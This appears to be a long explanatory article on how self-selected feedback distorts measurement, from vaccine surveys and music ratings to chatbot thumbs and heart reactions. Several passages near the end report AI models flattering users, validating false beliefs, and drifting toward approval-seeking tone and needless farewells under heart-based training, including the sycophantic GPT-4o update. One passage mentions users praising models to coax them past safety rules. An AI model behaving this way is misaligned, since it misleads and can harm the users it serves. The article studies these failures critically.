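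The Ipsos poll's 95% intervals contained the CDC figure in 10 of 11 waves, about as often as expected. The Facebook survey's intervals were too narrow to see on the article's chart, and they did not contain the CDC figure. In April, the Facebook survey's effective sample size for the national vaccination rate was below 10. By May, the Household Pulse's effective sample size was less than 1% of its nominal size.

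Both large surveys chose whom to invite rather than posting an open web form. Facebook drew its invitations at random from its users, and the Census Bureau drew from the roughly 81% of households on its address list for which it had a phone number or email address. But most of the people they invited did not respond. Reinhart and Tibshirani, who helped run the Facebook survey, treat a response rate of 2% as typical for that platform. Ipsos reported that about half of the people it invited responded, but everyone it invited had already agreed to join a panel. It also gave tablets and internet access to members who had none at home.

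The choice of weighting variables explains some of the error in the large surveys, but not all of it. The Facebook survey did not weight by race or education. Because it left out education, it underrepresented adults without a four-year degree by nearly 20 points even after weighting, and those adults were less likely to have had a vaccine. The Household Pulse weighted by both race and education and still overestimated vaccine uptake by 14 points.

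Bradley and colleagues also reweighted one Ipsos wave from March using only age and gender, the main traits in the Facebook survey's weights. This made the Ipsos estimate worse by one point, leaving it about 2 points too high, while Facebook's estimate for the same period was 11 points too high. Most of the difference therefore came from something other than the choice of weighting variables. Political affiliation and rural residence are plausible sources, since both are related to vaccination and neither large survey weighted by them.

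Small samples can also be inaccurate. Bradley and colleagues checked three more small or medium-sized online surveys, and two of them missed the CDC figure. Yang and colleagues compared the Indian edition of the Facebook survey with a telephone survey of about 2,700 people. The Facebook survey was typically off by 39 points, with an effective sample size of 2. The telephone survey used random sampling and did better, but it was still too inaccurate to rely on. It was off by 16 points, with an effective sample size of 9.

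### The reply from the Facebook survey's designers

Reinhart and Tibshirani replied to an earlier draft that put the Facebook survey's effective sample size at 20. They accepted that the survey overestimated vaccination and that a large sample doesn't guarantee accuracy, but they objected to judging the survey on a task it was not built for. They had designed it to spot sudden local rises in COVID symptoms. This requires tens of thousands of responses a day, and it can work even if every reading is too high, as long as the bias changes slowly.

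The researchers' best evidence concerns ranking the states by vaccination rate, which a government might want to do when deciding where to send help. A random sample of 20 Americans could not rank 50 states. To find out how many random respondents would be needed to rank the states as well as the Facebook survey did, the researchers simulated random samples of different sizes, divided among the states by population. Matching the survey took nearly 4,000 respondents on March 27, close to the survey's worst date, more than 70,000 earlier in the campaign, and 15,000 to 20,000 by summer.

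Their objection that the calculated correlation also picks up misreporting has some force here, because the surveys worded the question differently. The Facebook survey asked people whether they had been vaccinated. Ipsos asked whether they personally knew anyone who had, with "Yes, I have received the vaccine" as one of the answers. Reinhart and Tibshirani speculate that people embarrassed to be unvaccinated might find the Ipsos question easier to answer honestly, because they could still say yes on behalf of a relative. They also point out that errors can cancel. If only vaccinated people responded to a survey in a half-vaccinated country, and half of them misread the question and answered no, the estimate would be exactly right and the calculated correlation would be zero, despite extreme selection.

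Bradley and colleagues answer part of this in the published article, for which *Nature* lists Reinhart as a peer reviewer. They say that their correlation captures errors of every kind and can rise without any change in how people respond. They also point out that the effective sample size depends only on the total error, so it remains valid whatever caused the error. That seems right, since an estimate that is 17 points off is no more useful if some of the error came from false answers. But the comparison can't establish how much of the error was self-selection, and the difference in wording means that it is not a clean test of recruitment methods.

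The published article uses Kendall's rank correlation to measure how well each survey's ranking of the states agreed with the CDC's. This is the share of pairs of states in the right order minus the share in the wrong order. The Facebook survey scored 0.31 in March and 0.78 in May. Ignoring ties, it ordered about 66% of pairs correctly in March and 89% in May, compared with 50% for guessing. The improvement fits Reinhart and Tibshirani's explanation. In March the states' true rates all lay between 20% and 40%, so even 20,000 random respondents would have reached a correlation of only about 0.5. The article doesn't estimate the random sample needed for ranking, so it doesn't contradict their figures of thousands and tens of thousands.

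Reinhart and Tibshirani still disagree with Bradley and colleagues about trends. Reinhart and Tibshirani say the survey tracked them well, while Bradley and colleagues say it exaggerated the rise in vaccination, since its error grew from a few points in January to 17 in May. Both can be right over different periods. Yang and colleagues found that the survey typically overstated the change between consecutive readings by 0.7 points, which is minor for one week but would add up to about 10 points over 14 weeks.

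Yang and colleagues also found that the survey understated the gap between men's and women's vaccination rates, but its effective sample size was about 2,000 for estimating that gap, compared with 7 for the overall rate. Comparing two versions of a chatbot that differ by a single point is harder, more like ranking the states in March, which required a large sample even without bias.

### Songs users chose and songs drawn at random

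The vaccine surveys mix selection with misreporting, but an older study of music ratings separates the two better. In 2006 Yahoo! ran LaunchCast, an internet radio service that let listeners rate the current song from one to five stars and used the ratings to choose what to play next. Marlin, Zemel and colleagues (2007), in *Collaborative Filtering and the Missing at Random Assumption*, invited listeners to each rate ten songs drawn at random from a set of 1,000. Participants could play a 30-second clip of each song before rating it. The researchers then looked up the ratings these people had already given songs from that set during normal listening.

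The study drew 35,786 participants, and the main analysis covers the 5,400 who had already rated at least ten of the songs. Participants often gave four or five stars to songs they had chosen to rate, but they gave mostly low ratings to randomly selected songs, with many times fewer fours and fives.

In about 1,700 cases, someone had rated the same song in the research study and on their own radio station, and the two ratings generally agreed. The difference between the distributions therefore came mostly from which songs people rated, rather than from people being harsher in the study. The study chose songs at random, but its listeners were still self-selected because they had clicked on a link to take part.

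With both sets of ratings in hand, Marlin and colleagues could estimate how likely a listener was to have rated a song, given what they thought of it:

| Listener's opinion of the song | Chance that the listener had rated it |
|---|---|
| 1 star | 1.4% |
| 2 stars | 1.1% |
| 3 stars | 2.7% |
| 4 stars | 6.3% |
| 5 stars | 22.5% |

A five-star song was 16 times as likely to get a rating as a one-star song. If a listener's true opinions were spread evenly from one to five stars, their average would be 3. Given these chances, however, 66% of the ratings that reached Yahoo! would be five stars, and the average would be about 4.4.

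When asked how often they rated songs, 78% of listeners answered "very often" for songs they hated, compared with 94% for songs they loved and 37% for songs they felt neutral about. Given those answers, the database should have contained plenty of one-star ratings. It didn't, probably because the service learned from listeners' ratings and seldom played them songs they hated. Much of the selection would then have happened before listeners chose whether to rate a song. Something similar could happen with a chatbot if users stop bringing it the tasks it does badly.

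#### What the chosen ratings did to prediction

LaunchCast needed to predict how much listeners would like songs they had not yet rated. Marlin and colleagues trained two versions of a model that grouped users with similar tastes. They trained both on about 218,000 ratings of songs that 10,000 users had chosen to rate, then tested them on 50,000 ratings of random songs. The version that treated the training ratings as representative was off by 1.21 stars on average. The version that included the chances in the table above was off by 0.71 stars, more than 40% less.

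As the researchers allowed the first version more groups of users, it fitted the chosen ratings better but predicted the random ones slightly worse.

The second version succeeded because it used a small amount of random data. The researchers had estimated the chances in the table from 4,000 random ratings by 400 participants whom they kept out of the test. When the model had to learn those chances during training, with the earlier estimates only as a guide, it did better than the version that ignored selection but came nowhere near 0.71. It tended to converge on a solution in which almost every missing rating was two stars. Even 218,000 chosen ratings did not contain enough information to correct for how they were selected.

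Yahoo! later released a version of the data to researchers. In *Collaborative Prediction and Ranking with Non-Random Missing Data*, Marlin and Zemel (2009) used it to study what happens when the test ratings are self-selected too. They trained several models on ratings of songs users had chosen to rate, then tested each model on both chosen and randomly selected songs. On chosen songs, the grouping model that ignored selection predicted ratings significantly better than the two versions that accounted for it. On random songs it did worse than both, so a company that tested these three models only on volunteered ratings would have picked the least accurate one for songs in general.

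Marlin, Zemel and colleagues (2011) describe an extreme case in *Recommender Systems*. Suppose people rate a video only when they would give it five stars. A model trained on those ratings learns to predict five stars for everything. If the test ratings come from the same source, its test error is zero, even if every unrated video deserves one star. YouTube was not far from this at the time, with about 90% of its ratings at five stars.

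The 2007 models are too old to show what current ones can do, but researchers still use the design because data of this kind are rare. *Asymmetric Tri-training for Debiasing Missing-Not-At-Random Explicit Feedback* (2019) used the Yahoo! ratings together with a smaller dataset in which 290 paid online workers rated coats. *not-MIWAE* (2020) used the ratings of random songs to compare methods that ignore selection with methods that model it. *Identifiable Deep Latent Variable Models for MNAR Data* (2026) used the same ratings as a test, and several newer models trained on the chosen songs produced distributions closer to those of the random-song ratings.

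*Towards Reliable Recommender Systems for Rating Data* (2024) reports lower prediction error on ratings of random songs than on the far more numerous ratings of songs users chose. But each model was tested on the same kind of ratings it was trained on, and the random ratings may be easier to predict because most of them are low and so cluster together. The result doesn't show that a model trained on random ratings would do better than one trained on chosen ratings if both took the same test.

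### Without an official count

No agency counts how many chatbot answers satisfied the people who asked for them, so the calculation that Meng and Bradley et al. made can't be done for chatbot feedback, and their numbers can't be used instead. Even the direction of the bias varies. Trump voters were underrepresented in one survey, vaccinated people were overrepresented in others, and songs people loved dominated the ratings on LaunchCast.

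Marlin and colleagues suggested in 2011 that the form of the bias depends on what people gain by rating. On LaunchCast, rating was the only way listeners could control the music, so they had reason to rate both what they loved and what they couldn't stand. A thumbs-down usually does much less for a chatbot user, who can just ask again for a better answer. Chatbot users therefore may not rate the way radio listeners do, and users of one chatbot may not rate like users of another with a different button.

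Developers can still make a partial check by comparing rated and unrated conversations on traits they know for both, such as language, length and whether the user pays. If the two groups differ, the ratings are not a representative sample. A match would prove much less, since the Household Pulse matched the country on education and race and its estimates were still far off.

The Yahoo! study is the more useful precedent because its researchers, like chatbot developers, had no official count to check against. They chose the songs themselves and asked people to rate them. A chatbot developer could do the same with a random set of answers, though the people asked would still have to reply. The 4,000 ratings used to correct LaunchCast's predictions were less than 2% of the number the model trained on.

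## Who gives feedback in deployed assistants

Records of real products show how often people react, and they offer some clues about who those people are and what prompts them.

### A coding assistant at Google

Cider Chat is an AI assistant in the code editor used by Google's developers. Each answer has thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. In *Reading Between the Lines*, Nam, Salawa and Chandra (2025) studied nine weeks of its logs from spring 2025, using a random sample of 372 developers who had each made more than ten requests. These developers sent about 36,000 messages and pressed the thumbs buttons about 200 times. That is 0.6% of messages, or roughly one press for every two developers.

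To look for reactions in what developers typed, the researchers then had a language model rate the tone of every message that followed an answer, on a five-point scale from extremely negative to extremely positive. The model often misclassified pasted error messages as anger, so the researchers had it pick out the developer's own words and rate those again. About 7% of all messages were rated negative and 1% positive, so tone gave a signal on about 8% of messages, more than 13 times as often as the buttons did.

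These labels are rough: they matched the verdict of two human readers 75% of the time. Only 32 messages had both a thumbs-up or thumbs-down rating and a non-neutral tone, which is enough to show that rating and tone tend to agree, but not much more.

Nam and colleagues suggest that the feedback skews negative because pointing out a mistake may get a developer a better answer, while saying thank you gets them nothing.

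### Thumbs on Claude conversations

Ratings of Anthropic's assistant Claude lean the other way. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for conversations with "disempowerment potential", meaning that they could lead users to believe false things, adopt the AI's moral judgments, or act in ways that don't fit their own values. In some, Claude confirmed users' stories of being stalked and watched. In others, it wrote entire messages to romantic partners, which users seemed to send word for word.

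Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations for a limited time but keeps rated ones for longer. To study trends, the researchers therefore had to use thumbs data, and their historical record contains only conversations that someone chose to rate. They sampled 563,612 of these, with about 42,857 from each full month:

| Month | Thumbs-up share |
|---|---|
| October 2024 | 75.7% |
| December 2024 | 72.8% |
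| March 2025 | 80.8% |
| July 2025 | 83.7% |
| October 2025 | 83.7% |

Sampling error on each figure is only about 0.4 points either way, so chance doesn't explain the 11-point rise between December and the following October. But a change in who rates could explain all of it. The ratio of thumbs-up to thumbs-down rose from 2.7 to 5.1, a factor of 1.9. If 1% of satisfied users rated throughout, while the share of dissatisfied users who rated fell from 2% to 1.04%, the thumbs-up share would have risen by the same amount even if Claude's users were no happier.

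Sharma and colleagues warn against comparing rates in thumbs data directly with rates in general traffic, because people who rate are a self-selected group. They still consider trends within the thumbs data informative. That seems right only if the response ratio held steady, and they give a good reason to doubt that it did.

Their reason concerns another trend, a rise in the share of rated conversations with disempowerment potential. The rise was sharpest around June 2025. They point out that as models improve, fewer people have basic failures to complain about, so other kinds of conversation make up more of the ratings. Suppose 1,000 ratings include 50 flagged conversations and 300 complaints about broken code. If a better model eliminates 200 of those complaints, the flagged share rises from 5% to 6.25%, although the number of flagged conversations stays the same. The share of ratings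 about software development did fall over the period.

A changing mix of topics can't explain the whole rise, because disempowerment potential also became more common within the riskiest topics, such as mental health and relationships. More vulnerable people may have started rating, or users may have become more willing to confide in Claude. The increase roughly coincided with the release of new Claude models but built up gradually over several months. The researchers don't attribute it to any single cause.

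#### Approval of the flagged conversations

Conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential got a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than the baseline of about 80%. This was true of all three kinds of distortion, and the pattern was consistent across topics. The researchers conclude that users sometimes like such conversations, at least in the short term, and that training on these ratings could reward disempowering behaviour.

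The finding fits the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, in which everyone gave a rating and people rated the sycophantic chatbot higher. On its own, however, the finding is open to the same objection as the monthly trend, because the difference could come entirely from who chooses to rate. For example, 80% of users might be satisfied in both flagged and ordinary conversations. If satisfied and dissatisfied users are equally likely to rate ordinary conversations, those will show 80% approval. If satisfied users are 1.5 times as likely as dissatisfied ones to rate flagged conversations, perhaps because they feel grateful after an emotional exchange, those will show 85.7% approval.

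The researchers also looked for signs that harm had already happened. Approval was again above the baseline where users had adopted false beliefs, but well below it where they had acted on Claude's advice or judgments against their own values. The low approval doesn't show that thumbs ratings reliably catch such harm, because the markers for those cases often included the user expressing regret. Someone who regretted a message a week after sending it would normally have rated the conversation, if at all, before feeling that regret.

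### Which way the feedback leans

Cider Chat's messages contain seven complaints for every compliment, while Claude's thumbs ratings are mostly positive. *WildReward* (2026) reports on 10,000 follow-up messages from WildChat, a public collection of conversations between volunteers and GPT models. About 17% of these messages contained negative feedback, 1% contained positive feedback, and the other 82% contained no feedback.

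One way to compare these figures is to assume each product satisfied its users 80% of the time, then calculate the relative rates at which satisfied and dissatisfied users would have to give feedback to produce the observed balance.

| Signal | Positive to negative | How much likelier dissatisfied users must be to react |
|---|---|---|
| Thumbs on Claude conversations | 4 to 1 | About equally likely |
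| Messages to Google's assistant | 1 to 7 | 28 times |
| Follow-up messages in WildChat | 1 to 17 | 68 times |

Nobody knows whether 80% is right for any of them. For the two sets of messages, a different figure would be unlikely to change the direction of the bias. Satisfied developers at Google would be overrepresented only if fewer than one in eight answers satisfied them, which is implausible for a tool they kept using. The written messages therefore almost certainly overrepresent dissatisfaction.

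For Claude, it is unknown whether satisfied or dissatisfied users are more likely to rate. If true satisfaction was 70%, satisfied users were 1.7 times as likely to rate as dissatisfied ones. If it was 90%, dissatisfied users were 2.3 times as likely to rate as satisfied ones.

A developer who guesses wrong about which users respond more often can make the estimate worse. *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* assumes that dissatisfied users are 1.5 to 6 times as likely to respond as satisfied users. Under that assumption, Claude's overall figure of 79.8% implies true satisfaction between 86% and 96%. But if satisfied users were instead 1.5 times as likely to respond, true satisfaction would be about 72%, and the correction would have moved the estimate further from it.

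Some of the contrast comes from the type of signal rather than the product, since a typed complaint can improve the next answer and a thumbs-up or thumbs-down usually can't. Ratings and messages in the same product may well be skewed in opposite directions, so a response ratio measured for one isn't safe to apply to the other.

### Why people stay silent

Some users give no feedback because they are content, but a developer can't assume that silence means even mild approval. Of the 78 people in Cooper and Zafiroglu's 2023 survey who had given no feedback through ChatGPT's interface, 17 said that they were satisfied and hadn't felt the need. Another 21 lacked the time or interest, seven didn't know how, and only one was dissatisfied and thought that feedback wouldn't help. The survey missed the people most likely to have been both silent and unhappy, those who had tried ChatGPT and disliked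 it so much that they no longer thought of themselves as users.

Interviews have found many users who are dissatisfied but give no feedback. In *Feedback by Design*, Sharma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked 16 people what they did when a chatbot let them down. Eleven used chatbots for complex work at technology companies and universities. The other five, who included school teachers and retired people, mostly asked for things like recommendations and general facts.

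The experienced users often just repeated or reworded the request. If that failed, they started a new conversation, tried a rival chatbot, or fixed the flawed answer themselves. One stopped correcting the model once it had got basic things wrong more than twice. Another gave up on a task after 15 to 20 minutes. Several struggled to explain what was wrong with an answer. The less experienced users tended to give up, and some hadn't realised they could give feedback.

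A log reveals some of this, since a reworded request is visible there, but it usually can't show that someone moved to a competitor.

For a second study, the researchers built a version of the chatbot interface that helped users notice and describe problems. Twenty people tried both this version and ordinary ChatGPT, and they gave more frequent and more detailed feedback with the new design. That should help a model fix its answers. But the feedback would become more representative only if the extra comments came from people who used to be silent, and a study of 20 people recruited to use the interface can't show whether they would.

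### What a deployment log leaves out

A full log of conversations avoids the problem of who presses the feedback button, but it is still limited by who uses the product, how long they keep using it and how much they write.

Neither of the public logs WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M represents what people in general ask AI to do. WildChat's users got free access to GPT models in exchange for sharing their conversations, so someone with a confidential contract to check had good reason to use another service. LMSYS-Chat-1M comes from the voting site Chatbot Arena, and its conversations are shorter and contain more odd or badly defined requests. Company logs aren't general samples either. Sharma and colleagues note that different assistants attract different kinds of people, so the rates they report for Claude may not hold for its competitors.

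Frustrated users also seem more likely to stop using an assistant, which would leave fewer of them in later logs. Nam and colleagues compared the tone of each developer's messages over four weeks with whether that developer used the assistant at all in the next four. Those who didn't return had tended to be more negative, though the correlation was only 0.15 and developers stop using tools for many reasons. The study had already excluded anyone with ten or fewer requests, a threshold based on the median. This removed people who had only typed a greeting, but it would also have removed anyone who gave up after three bad answers.

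Frustrated users can be overrepresented in a log when their conversations run longer. Google's conversations with a negative tone averaged about 10 turns, compared with 6 for positive ones and 4 for neutral ones. If 20 of 100 conversations are negative and the rest neutral, the negative ones account for 38% of turns. An analyst who samples turns at random will therefore see nearly twice as much frustration as one who samples conversations.

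A log can understate dissatisfaction because unhappy people leave, and overstate it because they write more before they go. These errors won't generally cancel out.

### Feedback hidden in conversations

Because so few people press feedback buttons, researchers have tried to extract feedback from what users write in chat logs and train models on it. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) tested this on WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*. They read 109 conversations and marked every message in which a user praised an answer, pointed out a mistake, asked for something missing or reworded the request.

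Under that definition, feedback is common. Among second messages, 30 of 34 in WildChat and 43 of 74 in LMSYS contained feedback, most of it negative. *WildReward* found feedback in only 18% of WildChat follow-ups, and much of the difference is probably because the teams counted different things as feedback. For example, Liu and colleagues count a request to add a label to a chart as negative feedback, but another reader might see it as the next step in the task.

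Reading conversations by hand doesn't scale, so a language model did the labelling. In a test on the conversations that had been read by hand, it found only 36% of the feedback, and 39% of the messages it marked as feedback were not feedback. Training data built this way depend on which users choose to comment, and also on the model, which recognises some comments more easily than others.

Praise was a poor guide to quality. In both logs, the requests that led to praise were slightly more toxic than average, and users often praised the model for complying with inappropriate requests. In LMSYS, many of these users were trying to get the model to break its safety rules and praised it to encourage it to continue. Requests that drew praise had the lowest average quality in LMSYS but the highest in WildChat, where people may have been rewarding good answers to demanding questions. Training on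 praise from both logs would therefore teach a model two quite different things.

#### Training on the complaints

Liu and colleagues therefore focused on answers that users had complained about. They had a stronger model, GPT-4o-mini, write new answers, either from the original request alone or from both the request and the complaint. They then trained two small models, Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B, on 20,000 conversations at a time.

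Including the complaint helped in three of four comparisons on MT-Bench, a set of 80 short two-part questions, and made almost no difference in the fourth. It hurt in all four comparisons on WildBench, whose questions are longer and more complex. Mistral trained on WildChat had the largest drop, from 51.7 to 31.8. The researchers suspect that learning to guess at what users left unsaid makes a model worse at following clear instructions.

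Another experiment tested whether complaints at least identify the conversations most worth training on. GPT-4o-mini rewrote answers from conversations that had drawn complaints and answers to randomly chosen requests, in both cases without seeing any feedback. On WildBench, models trained on the random conversations did slightly better in all four comparisons. Three of the four gaps were under one point, so this doesn't show that complaints are harmful, but it suggests that self-selected conversations were no better for training than a random draw from the same log.

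#### The reply

*User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* disputes the conclusion that such feedback is too noisy to be very useful. It attributes that conclusion to the evaluation, in which Liu and colleagues used AI models to score the answers.

For a clean test, they inserted errors into good answers, for example by reversing cause and effect or deleting an essential detail. Models then revised the answers with and without a simulated complaint that explained the fix. On real conversations, feedback raised the share of problems resolved from 70% to 89% for a larger model and from 26% to 53% for a smaller one. For the real conversations in which only the revision made with feedback solved the problem, they asked an AI judge which revision was better. It chose the correct one 34% of the time for the larger model and 54% for the smaller. The judge tended to favour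 changes in style over substance.

The experiments with inserted errors are convincing because the researchers knew what was wrong with each answer. The figures for real conversations are weaker, since a revision counted as a success if it did what the user's feedback asked, which favors the version that had seen the feedback. Human annotators also agreed with the automated verdicts much less on real conversations (a kappa of 0.24, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance) than on the artificial ones (0.81).

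The reply weakens the finding that complaints made answers worse, since a judge that misses corrections would undervalue the benefit. It does less to weaken the comparison with random conversations, because none of the rewritten answers in that test used feedback. The reply's experiments also covered only the immediate revision of an answer, though its researchers expect the benefit to carry over to training.

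### A useful complaint is still a selected one

Feedback can be very good for correcting an answer and still be a poor measure of how often answers need correcting. One user who knows the right date is enough to fix a wrong one, however unusual that user is.

Suppose that a chatbot invents citations in 100 answers and gets cooking times wrong in 300. Half of the academics who receive a false citation complain, but only 2% of the cooks do, because most of them think the oven is at fault. The developer receives 50 complaints about citations and six about cooking. All 56 are accurate, and each could lead to a better answer. But a developer who sets priorities by counting complaints will conclude that citations are about eight times as big a problem as cooking times, when cooking errors are three times as common. Training a model on the complaints would weight the two errors in the same skewed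 proportions.

Some complaints also shouldn't change what other people get. In the reply's example, a user asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan, which is no reason to give everyone vegan pasta. The researchers extracted feedback from real conversations, and an AI model classified only 47.9% of it as feedback that should apply to everyone who asked the same question. *WildReward* describes a related problem, in which users complain after a model has correctly refused a sensitive request.

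### Developers who wouldn't work without AI

Self-selection can also bias a randomised experiment if people choose whether to take part. The research group METR (2026) had this problem when measuring how much AI speeds up experienced programmers. In its early 2025 study, tasks took 19% longer when developers could use AI. In August 2025, METR began a new experiment with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Developers proposed tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly assigned whether they could use AI on each one.

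By then many developers didn't want to do half their work without AI, and more of them declined to join. Between 30% and 50% of the participants said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but would otherwise take 20. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made people choosier.

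Random assignment can't fix self-selection, because it happens after people have decided which tasks to submit. Suppose AI cuts the time needed by 60% on half of a developer's tasks and saves nothing on the other half, and all the tasks would take equally long without it. The average saving is 30%. If the developer holds back half of the tasks that AI speeds up, the experiment will measure an average saving of 20%, however many tasks it includes.

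In METR's raw estimates, AI cut the time tasks took by 18% for developers who had returned from the earlier study and by 4% for new recruits. Both confidence intervals included zero. METR thinks the true speedup is probably larger, but calls its data only very weak evidence of how much larger. The people missing from this study are the most enthusiastic AI users, who are likely to be among the best represented in a chatbot's feedback. METR is considering higher pay and shorter, more intensive experiments. It could also assign each developer to work either with or without AI throughout. This would remove some of the incentive to hold back tasks, but METR expects it would worsen the bias in who signs up.

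## Field tests of training on user reactions

A satisfaction figure skewed by who chooses to react misleads the people who read it. If developers also train a model on those reactions, the skew changes the answers everyone gets, including users who never react.

### What a reward model learns

Suppose an app offers one reaction, a heart, and its developer trains a reward model to predict which messages will get one. The usual training loss, called cross-entropy, charges the model $-\log s$ when a message it scored $s$ gets a heart, and $-\log(1-s)$ when the message gets nothing. If a share $p$ of messages of some kind get hearts, the average charge is

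$$-p\log s-(1-p)\log(1-s),$$

and the score that minimises it is $s=p$. With enough data, the score for a message settles on the chance that a message like it gets a heart.

*Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* treats a reaction as the product of two yes-or-no variables, whether the user liked the answer and whether the user acted. The chance of a reaction is therefore $p = q \times a$, where $q$ is the share of users the answer pleases and $a$ is the chance that a pleased user reacts. *Unbiased Recommender Learning from Missing-Not-At-Random Implicit Feedback* (2019) had already split clicks in a similar way for recommender systems, treating the probability of a click as the chance that a person sees an item multiplied by the item's relevance to that person. A developer who counts every answer without a reaction as a failure gets a reward model that estimates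 $q \times a$, and may easily mistake its score for $q$.

Suppose a plain answer to a question pleases 90% of readers, and 0.1% of those pleased leave a heart. An effusive answer to the same question pleases only 70%, but 0.2% of those pleased leave a heart. The share of all readers who leave a heart will settle at 0.09% for the plain answer and 0.14% for the effusive one, so training will favour the effusive answer. After 10,000 showings of each, the expected counts are 9 and 14 hearts, and the plain answer will be ahead by chance about one time in eight. After a million showings of each, the expected counts are 900 and 1,400, and the plain answer will almost never be ahead, so more data makes the reward model more likely to prefer the answer that pleases fewer people.

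Some developers also offer a thumbs-down and train only on messages that users rated. The score then settles on $qa/(qa+(1-q)b)$, where $b$ is the rate at which displeased users react. This is the approval rate among users who react. As when comparing two models, better answers are sure to score higher only if the response ratio $a/b$ is the same for every answer. If the ratio is 1/5 for the plain answer and 1 for the effusive one, the plain answer scores 64% and the effusive one scores 70%.

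People may heart a comforting message far more readily than tax advice. This difference does limited damage by itself, because training compares only answers to the same prompt. But the reward model learns from all the traffic at once, so it may score answers to a tax question by what earned hearts in late-night chats.

### Hearts on Meta's chatbot

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta trained a chatbot on user reactions and tested it on live users. People using Meta AI could press and hold a message to give it a heart, but only about 0.1% of messages got one. The hearts clustered in companionship, recommendations and personal writing, and people often used them to end a conversation warmly.

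The team assembled a million training examples, raised the share with hearts to 10% and labelled the rest zero, so the lack of a heart counted as a negative. This resampling multiplies the odds of a heart by about 111 for every kind of message, which makes a rare event easier to learn but doesn't change how the kinds rank. In the example above, heart rates of 0.09% and 0.14% would become 9.1% and 13.5%.

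Users seldom react positively when a chatbot refuses a request, so the reward model sometimes gave low scores to correct refusals. The researchers tried to filter these cases out of the training data with a small safety classifier, but this barely helped. They left the data largely unchanged and relied on a separate safety reward to offset the effect.

They then trained three versions of a Llama 3 chatbot with 70 billion parameters. For each prompt, the chatbot wrote four answers and learned from the one with the highest reward, with a penalty for drifting too far from the original model. All three versions had a weight of 0.7 on a helpfulness reward and 0.3 on a safety reward, both based on expert annotators' judgments. The weight on hearts was 0, 0.1 or 0.3. Meta randomly assigned users to the versions, and each version answered at least a million prompts.

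| | Heart weight 0 | Heart weight 0.1 | Heart weight 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in heart rate | baseline | +9.7% | +28% |
| Average helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations on test prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Needless refusals on test prompts | 14.9% | 13.8% | 14.6% |
| Messages containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

In a million messages, a 28% rise means about 280 extra hearts, and a 9.7% rise means about 97. The reported 95% confidence intervals run from 19% to 37% for the larger effect and from 1% to 19% for the smaller. These intervals treat every prompt as independent, but one enthusiastic user can leave many hearts, so the true intervals are probably wider. The larger effect would very likely still be statistically significant after correcting for this, but the smaller one might not be.

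The loss in helpfulness was real but small. Under the usual rule for turning scores into preferences, a drop of 0.25 points means that annotators would prefer the new answer to the baseline's about 44% of the time, rather than 50%. Safety violations rose by just over one percentage point, and Han and colleagues give no margin of error for this result. Even so, they are slightly generous in saying that training maintained helpfulness and safety.

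Most of the visible change was in tone. Answers became bubblier and used more exclamation marks, though their length hardly changed. The rate of heart reactions rose most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. Answers from both versions trained on hearts contained about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline's.

Models trained on heart reactions also said goodbye more often. In the training data, messages containing "bye" had been twice as likely as average to get a heart, presumably because contented people react as they leave. The reward model therefore scored farewells higher, even though a farewell doesn't cause the pleasant conversation before it. The version with the largest weight on hearts began ending conversations for no reason, with phrases like "Bye! Sending Love!" When one user typed gibberish several times in a row, it kept saying goodbye.

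These farewells probably account for little of the 28% rise in the rate of heart reactions. If they still drew hearts at twice the average rate, their appearance in an extra 2% of messages would have raised that rate by about 2%. The rest of the rise presumably came from the warmer tone.

It's unclear whether people liked the warmer chatbot more. The live heart rate is also $q \times a$, since Meta counted every prompt without a heart as zero. If 70% of the baseline's answers pleased people, a 28% rise in the heart rate could mean that 90% of answers now pleased them, or that the share stayed at 70% and pleased users became 28% more likely to press the heart. If more than 78% of the baseline's answers pleased people, better answers alone couldn't explain the whole rise, because a 28% increase from 78% reaches about 100%.

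### The case for hearts

Han and colleagues don't claim that hearts measure satisfaction directly. They call them a practical proxy and offer two main pieces of evidence.

The reward model scored ten chatbot versions, none of which had been trained to earn hearts, on the same 10,000 prompts. The average scores correlated at 0.95 with the changes in heart rate those versions produced in live tests. This is strong evidence that the reward model predicts hearts. But both measures are based on hearts, so the correlation could be just as high if hearts had nothing to do with satisfaction.

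It is also weaker evidence about chatbots that train against the score, which can find answers that the reward model overrates. Nie and colleagues saw this with a later Meta chatbot. In Han and colleagues' own test, the predictions were reasonably accurate. Average predicted scores rose by 18% and 33%, and the live increases of 9.7% and 28% were within sampling error of those figures. But Han and colleagues found that the reward model was poor at telling factual answers from false ones, and they recommend using it only alongside separate checks on factuality, helpfulness and safety.

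The link to retention is better evidence, because people can return to a product without pressing any button. The researchers looked at new users' first day and whether they were active eight to fourteen days later. After controlling for factors such as the number of prompts, they found that a rate of heart reactions ten percentage points higher was associated with 8% higher odds of staying. The same increase was associated with 5% higher odds for thumbs-up and 7% lower odds for thumbs-down.

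Users heart an average of one message per thousand, so someone who hearts an extra tenth of their messages is very unusual and may just enjoy chatbots. Even if the link between hearts and retention were causal, raising the heart rate from 0.1% to 0.128% would increase the odds of staying by only about 0.02%. The A/B test could have compared retention across the three versions directly, but Han and colleagues don't report that comparison.

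More data did solve another of the team's problems. Reward models usually learn from pairs of answers to the same prompt, whereas users give hearts to single messages. To measure the effect, the researchers took a public set of paired preferences, kept one answer from each pair at random, and trained on the single labels. Accuracy fell by only 3%, and the gap became marginal beyond 100,000 examples. But every answer in that experiment had a label, so it didn't test whether more data could make up for labels that users never gave.

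### GPT-4o and the limits of an A/B test

The thumbs-based reward signal was one of several changes in the GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025, along with changes to memory and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI thinks that together they may have caused the sycophancy. The new model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions.

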